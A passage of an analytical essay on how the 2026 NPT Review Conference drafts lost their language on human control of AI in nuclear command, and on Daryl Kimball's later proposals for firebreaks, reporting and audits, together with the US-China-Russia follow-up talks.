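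The delegations that had asked for a mention of use decisions got it, but Rev. 1 covered only decisions to employ nuclear weapons, whereas the zero draft had covered the weapons as a whole. Viet had in effect combined the 2022 pledge's words "control and involvement" with the narrow scope of the Lima statement. Only the rest of the paragraph, which called for discussions among all parties and for measures to reduce the risks of AI, would have covered early warning and decision support.

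Rev. 2, dated 17 May, strengthened the demand slightly by calling for "full and effective" maintenance of human control. It dropped the references to entangled forces and to interference in command and control. It added that the parties should make the most of what new technologies could do for disarmament and non-proliferation.

Rev. 3 appeared four days later, on 21 May. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, compared it with Rev. 2 that day and found that no explicit language on human control remained. Viet had cut the document overnight from 93 operative paragraphs to 45. A list of possible topics for reducing risk replaced the old paragraph and included "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". The nuclear-weapon states would only "explore voluntary measures", with a reminder that no single set of measures suits everyone. Rev. 3 also left out Rev. 2's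 request that Russia and the United States voluntarily keep to the New START limits. Kimball put those limits first, and the language on AI might have followed from them.

The last draft, which the UN calls Rev. 4 and most other accounts cite as CRP.4, came out overnight before the closing day. It no longer contained the words "artificial intelligence" or "human control", but it kept a general reference to emerging technologies. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) is therefore right that negotiators removed all language pertaining to AI, and the United Nations is also right to list discussions on the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" among the things the draft still contained. On this subject, the text was about where the unadopted 2022 draft had been.

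Another part of the document might have made up for some of the loss. Under Rev. 3, each of the five nuclear-weapon states would have had one open session at each Review Conference to discuss its national report, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected questions in advance. A delegation could have asked Russia what a "decisive role" for human judgement involves, or asked the United States which steps in informing the President need a human. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes how the last draft weakened this too. The draft limited the sessions to the next review cycle, dropped the requirement that they be interactive and moved them to a "private plenary", which probably excluded outside organisations.

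### Was it only Russia?

Sethi and Samudra report that the reference to human control was dropped after Russia objected to it as unnecessary. Rauf (2026) writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* that Russia "alone" had opposed the language on AI in command and control. Neither account quotes a statement by the Russian delegation. Rauf seems to place the deletion in the last draft, but Elbahtimy's comparison shows that it had already happened in Rev. 3.

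The reporting from the conference is consistent with Rauf's claim but does not prove it. Flatoff and Kimball recorded objections by the United States, China, France and Russia to other paragraphs of the first two drafts, but none by any of the five nuclear-weapon states to this one. If several of them had attacked it openly, the reporting would probably have mentioned it. But Viet also held private consultations, and other governments that opposed the paragraph could have stayed silent and let Russia object. Elbahtimy thought the deletion would ease objections from "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", which suggests more than one state, but named none. Russia very probably objected, but it is less certain that it was the only state to do so, although no account names another.

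Russia's objection seems inconsistent with its own national report. If human judgement already plays a decisive role in Russia's nuclear forces, Russia should have had little trouble accepting a sentence calling for human control, and Rev. 1 and Rev. 2 would even have welcomed statements like Russia's. Russia may have meant by "unnecessary" that it already did what the sentence called for. More likely, it objected to the rest of the paragraph, under which all parties to the treaty would have held discussions with a view to agreeing on measures. Russia had told the General Assembly in 2025 that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first, and the Arms Control Association judges that Russia generally prefers to regulate military AI on its own.

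Sethi and Samudra conclude more broadly that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use open as a bargaining chip. This is hard to reconcile with the reports in which the United States, France and Russia had just restated their policies, and Sethi and Samudra name only Russia as an objector. A simpler explanation for much of what happened is that Viet was removing whatever prevented consensus. The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting on the afternoon of 18 May, gives an example on another subject. The Netherlands and Italy asked Viet to delete a paragraph on the stationing of US nuclear weapons in allied countries, and Germany also preferred deletion. Viet replied that he had heard the message. The paragraph remained in Rev. 3 but not in the last draft.

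### Iran

The dispute that ended the conference began on its first morning, when the United States objected to Iran's election as one of more than thirty vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. According to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), the United States reportedly considered demanding a vote, which could have stopped the conference before it started, but other delegations persuaded it to dissociate itself from the election instead. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and gone to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

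By the last day, one paragraph of the draft was still in brackets, which usually means that delegations have not agreed on the text. It expressed concern about violations of safeguards obligations and ended, "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the US delegation insisted on language faulting Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran would not accept being named and also wanted an earlier passage about the attacks on its facilities restored.

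Viet decided not to put the draft forward, which would have made one side block it in public. He told reporters that "no one blocked consensus" because there had been none to block. The US delegate said that the United States had been ready to accept the last draft and accused Iran of holding the other parties "hostage". Viet called the Iran language "a very important reason" for the failure but mentioned difficulties in more than one section. Elbahtimy found that the final text had been so watered down that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether it passed.

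AI played no part in the breakdown. By 21 May the draft no longer contained the demand for human control, so even if the United States and Iran had found a compromise the next day, the parties would have adopted a document without it. The conference was the third in a row to fail, after those of 2015 and 2022. The next Preparatory Committee meets in 2028 and the next Review Conference in 2031.

### Kimball's account of the failure

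On the closing day Kimball said that the Iranian dispute could not be resolved at an NPT conference and needed sustained diplomacy elsewhere. He criticized the five nuclear-weapon states more sharply for what they had done to the rest of the document, accusing them in the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against states without nuclear weapons. As an example of the result, the press release cites paragraph four of the last draft, which called only for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions", although Article VI requires negotiations. In their June article, Flatoff and Kimball wrote that the five had "worked together to methodically eliminate" the more specific commitments.

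The drafts support the second half of that charge. According to the UN's account, the deletions included language on the urgency of disarmament, no first use, a successor to New START and a halt to producing material for bombs. There is less evidence that the five coordinated these deletions. Kimball gave no example of intimidation in the press release, and several states with separate objections could have produced much the same text. The five also did not always get their way. Kimball called it a "bright spot" that other parties had kept language supporting the test ban treaty despite American opposition.

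They gave separate explanations. France and Russia complained that the stronger wording in Rev. 1 would "disconnect disarmament efforts from the strategic context". Flatoff and Kimball answered that disarmament under the NPT is not conditional on a better security environment. The American delegate, as Rauf quotes him, told the closing session that "this is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". The United States did propose multilateral talks on "strategic stability", which France and the United Kingdom supported in a joint statement on 21 May. But China's disarmament chief had already said that Beijing had "no interest" in such talks, which he saw as a US attempt to pass its own responsibility for disarmament to others. After the conference, Russia's deputy foreign minister said that the conditions for such a dialogue were lacking, according to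 the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

Neither the press release nor the June article mentions AI or the lost paragraph on human control, although Flatoff and Kimball had tracked that paragraph through the first two drafts. Kimball returned to the subject in July.

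## After the conference: Kimball's proposals for turning the pledge into rules

On 14 July 2026, less than two months after the Review Conference failed, Kimball spoke to an assembly of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer retreat near Rome. He wanted the nuclear-armed states to add specific limits on AI to their human-control pledges and to report regularly on how they use it. In September, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball's (2026) editorial for *Arms Control Today*, repeated most of these proposals and added a call for independent audits.

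### Why the pledges are not enough

Kimball thinks the pledges have achieved something, and he sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. India and Pakistan have made statements similar to those of the five, as the Arms Control Association notes in its factsheet. But in the Association's August 2026 letter to supporters, *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, Kimball called the consensus "loose" and the human-in-the-loop principle "woefully insufficient".

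One reason is that governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold each other to account. Each can endorse the principle and then decide for itself what the principle requires.

His other reason applies even if every government defines its terms and keeps its word. AI can pick out what seems relevant in sensor data, combine it into a single picture and suggest responses before the information reaches the president. The president still decides, but based on what the software has passed on. Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may get algorithm-generated options that leave out more creative solutions. Leaders under stress are also prone to automation bias, and AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

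Klare and Liang had written for the Arms Control Association in 2024 that developers of warning software would have to rely on simulations because there is little real-world data on nuclear operations. A program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks, they wrote, might learn patterns that mean little in practice and mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

Kimball draws heavily on John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) pointed out that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks also feed into these systems or could. Leaders may therefore not know that AI has shaped what they are told.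 For example, a language model might help write an assessment unrelated to nuclear weapons, and planners might later draw on it without knowing where it came from. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, delivered at an Association briefing on 11 September, Shanahan (2026) said that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and not from giving it authority over the weapons.

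Shanahan's article supports Kimball's claim, but the pledge of human control does rule out automated launch authority, which Shanahan called one of the gravest risks and "relatively easy to proscribe". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to a machine anyway, which would make the pledge less useful. It also argues that AI raises the risk of humans choosing war through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed.

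Kimball has less support for his claims about how far militaries have gone in adopting AI. In September he wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to put AI into nuclear command and control. A year earlier, Shanahan had seen no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought indirect use "all but certain". Kimball's best evidence is from March 2026, when the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to its mission for analysing data. This shows that AI is used close to nuclear decisions, but not what part it plays in them, and it is not evidence about Russia or China.

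Kimball also wrote that India had used AI-enabled autonomous weapons against nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, the kind of attack he fears could provoke nuclear retaliation. He gave no details or source. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan in that conflict but doesn't mention AI in them. His argument that a pledge of human control is insufficient doesn't depend on this example, because it concerns how people and software are likely to fail together. He cites no instance in which AI has misled a nuclear commander.

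### An illustration

Suppose a nuclear weapon has exploded over a naval base and more missiles may be on the way. An AI system ranks forty possible retaliatory strikes and shows the president the top three. The president picks the first within six minutes.

This satisfies the wording Biden and Xi agreed to in 2024, because a human decided to use the weapons. The 2022 pledge is harder to satisfy, since it also covers actions "critical to informing" the decision. The ranking was surely critical, because it removed thirty-seven options from the president's view. If no officer had time to check it, the government broke the pledge on its most natural reading. But the government could answer that officers maintained "human control and involvement" by testing the system beforehand and being able to override it, and no one has the authority to overrule that answer.

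Kimball proposes a rule against using AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans, or for "adaptive nuclear targeting" once nuclear weapons have been used in a conflict. The rule would probably prohibit the ranking system whatever the president did with its output, so nobody would have to judge how much control a president can exercise in six minutes. But if officers had chosen every target years before and the software only ranked their plans, a government could claim that the software had selected nothing. Kimball would presumably object, given his warning about menus of options, but the rule would have to cover ranking explicitly to rule out that claim.

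### Commitments and definitions

Kimball's first proposal is a formal commitment to keep human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments could make this commitment through coordinated action, such as matching declarations, or in a binding agreement, which he prefers. He addressed the proposal to all nuclear-armed states in July and to the "major" ones in September.

Others at the July assembly wanted a treaty outright. More than 200 people took part, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026), to which Kimball contributed. In the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration, the participants called for a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, "so that meaningful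 human control is maintained". They also asked nuclear states to review how vulnerable their forces are to unauthorised control or manipulation by AI. They did not name a forum for the negotiations or define "reckless", so it is unclear how much integration they would accept.

In a December 2024 comment, Russia had already rejected their other key term, "meaningful human control", as undefined, along with "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and even "predictability", according to the Arms Control Association. The objection has some merit, though it is convenient for a state that prefers to regulate itself. Kimball himself complains that there are no agreed definitions, and he doesn't supply one. In July he called for prohibitions that ensure "meaningful human control", and in September he wrote "effective human control", which is no clearer.

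Kimball does not reply directly to Russia in either text, but his more specific proposals suggest a reply, which is that two governments can agree not to connect one computer system to another even if they disagree about what "meaningful" means.

### Firebreaks and the military case for AI

That is roughly what Kimball means by a firebreak. He would keep AI early-warning tools physically disconnected from launch authority and add the automated "tripwires" against unapproved escalation that the Association proposed in 2024. Each government would have to build these safeguards into its own systems, and governments could work out common measures in technical talks.

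The Association is now working on the details with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. In the Network's *Firebreaks*, the three groups promise "a comprehensive menu of specific options" for AI safety in nuclear operations, in response to a call from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. Liang coordinates the Association's part.

Physical separation would prevent an accidental launch, but it would not help the president in the illustration, where the software influences the decision through a human who acts on its advice. Shanahan's point about ordinary intelligence systems raises the same difficulty, because AI has already shaped their output by the time it reaches nuclear command. His own remedies address that earlier stage. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and he wants military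 and intelligence leaders to study how AI in neighbouring systems affects nuclear decisions.

Many in the military would say that Kimball has the balance wrong. General Anthony Cotton, the previous head of Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI gives commanders a "decision advantage", and told the Senate in 2025 that it would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* notes that AI could give leaders more time by processing satellite and radar data faster. American early warning is already partly automated, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could improve how warning information is checked and presented. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Herbert Lin, 2025) sees benefits in planning and predictive maintenance,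 provided that states put avoiding catastrophe first and preserve human judgement in critical decisions.

Kimball replies that greater speed may come at the expense of human oversight. That is a fair answer to "decision advantage", but he does not address the claim that quicker analysis could give a leader more time to think. He and the generals also disagree less than it seems, because his firebreak would allow AI in early warning as long as it stays disconnected from launch authority. Klare and Liang, by contrast, thought it premature to rely on such algorithms there at all. Kimball and the generals disagree mainly about software that proposes targets and responses.

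### Reports, audits and verification

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts, describing the AI tools they use in nuclear command and control and how they reduce the risks. The group would also discuss further limits. The idea builds on resolution 80/23, which only invites states to share information. In September he wrote that military officials "should be required to report", and also proposed independent audits to check that they follow best practice.

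Verification is the most serious problem for these proposals. The Federation of American Scientists points out that states may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has but not what its software does, and the state can change that software overnight.

Audits are the closest Kimball comes to an answer, but he barely developed the idea. He did not say who would conduct them, who would see the results or who would decide what best practice is. An American auditor with a security clearance could report to Congress, but Moscow would have little reason to believe the findings, and no nuclear power is likely to let foreign auditors examine its command software. Physical separation may be the easiest of his measures to inspect, because checking whether two systems are connected is simpler than establishing how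 a model behaves, but states would still have to give inspectors access.

### More time to decide

Two of Kimball's proposals would apply with or without AI. He wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, under which leaders may have to order a counterattack within minutes of a warning, and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

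Ending prompt retaliation would probably help the president in the illustration more than any firebreak, because it would leave time to question the ranking. But AI may also push states to keep prompt retaliation. Klare and Liang described how drones and better data analysis could make mobile missile launchers easier to find. A state that feared losing its launchers might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning. Kimball mentions this threat to retaliatory forces but does not say how to persuade a government facing it to wait.

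Under a sole-purpose policy, a state would not use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack or a cyberattack. Software that mistook one conventional strike for another would be less dangerous, although a false report of a nuclear attack would be as dangerous as before. US policy seems to be moving the other way. NBC News reported in August that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official leading its nuclear strategy review, wants more "credible" options for regional nuclear war. Kimball told the network that relying more on tactical weapons would be dangerous because no one can count on keeping a nuclear war limited.

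### Who could begin

A common commitment can settle what human control means among the five nuclear-weapon states only if all of them join. A reporting body would be of little use if they did not report to it. A majority at the United Nations could set one up without their consent but could not make them take part. A sole-purpose agreement would also be hard to reach without all five, because each would worry about the ones that stayed out.

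The other proposals could start with fewer countries. Any government could separate its own warning and launch systems immediately. The United States and Russia, which have the two largest arsenals, could be the first to address prompt retaliation. Kimball asked U.S. President Trump and Chinese President Xi to use their meeting in Washington that month to launch high-level talks on nuclear risk reduction and "rules of the road" for AI in nuclear weapons systems.

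Kimball's emphasis had changed since July, when he still called the launcher freeze the "first step". In September he began his list with the commitment on human control and did not mention the freeze by name.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Shortly before the Washington summit, a group of American and Chinese security experts urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. Leaders might then have only minutes to work out whether the other side had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

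Trump and Xi took a small step in that direction. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported on 26 September that they had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel could be valuable if an AI system misbehaved and one side needed to tell the other that the incident wasn't an attack. But it is for managing accidents, whereas Kimball had asked for rules to prevent them.

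Officials from the five met in New York in the week of 5 October for another round of the P5 process. They did not publicise the talks, but Kimball reported them in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), based on anonymous accounts from diplomats. France, in the chair, had said in April that it would urge the five to discuss strategic risks, nuclear testing, material for bombs and strategic stability. AI could come under strategic risks, but none of the governments has said what they discussed. The General Assembly's disarmament committee was meeting at the same time, and AI in nuclear command was due on the Assembly's agenda under resolution 80/23. Kimball reported a public quarrel there over American accusations that China and Russia had secretly tested nuclear weapons.

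After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions that use AI, but "involved" is weaker than "control". The report also relies on one official's account in a television interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

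Putin joined them on 19 November for an 80-minute meeting. The three presidents announced "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but their statement set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing the risks, Liang reported in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Human control of AI is not among the points Liang lists from the statement. Liang did notice a possible shift when Xi, in remarks released before the meeting, did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will engage in arms control with them.

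In his December editorial for the Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball called the result "useful but woefully insufficient" and pointed out that the P5 process already offers such a dialogue and has produced nothing tangible on arms control. The day before the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had set a lower bar, saying it would be a significant outcome if the leaders committed to start expert dialogues and gave clear directives to do so. The presidents made the commitment but have published no directives.

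For his next steps, Kimball returned to the freeze on nuclear forces and US-Russian talks on a successor to New START. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests a different order. It thinks nuclear agreements on AI may be easier to reach than others, partly because worry about AI has already produced some cooperation while traditional arms control has stalled. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement fits that view, since they reached it without any agreement on arsenals. But the statement required little of either of them, whereas firebreaks or audits would require both governments to change or reveal something about their own systems.
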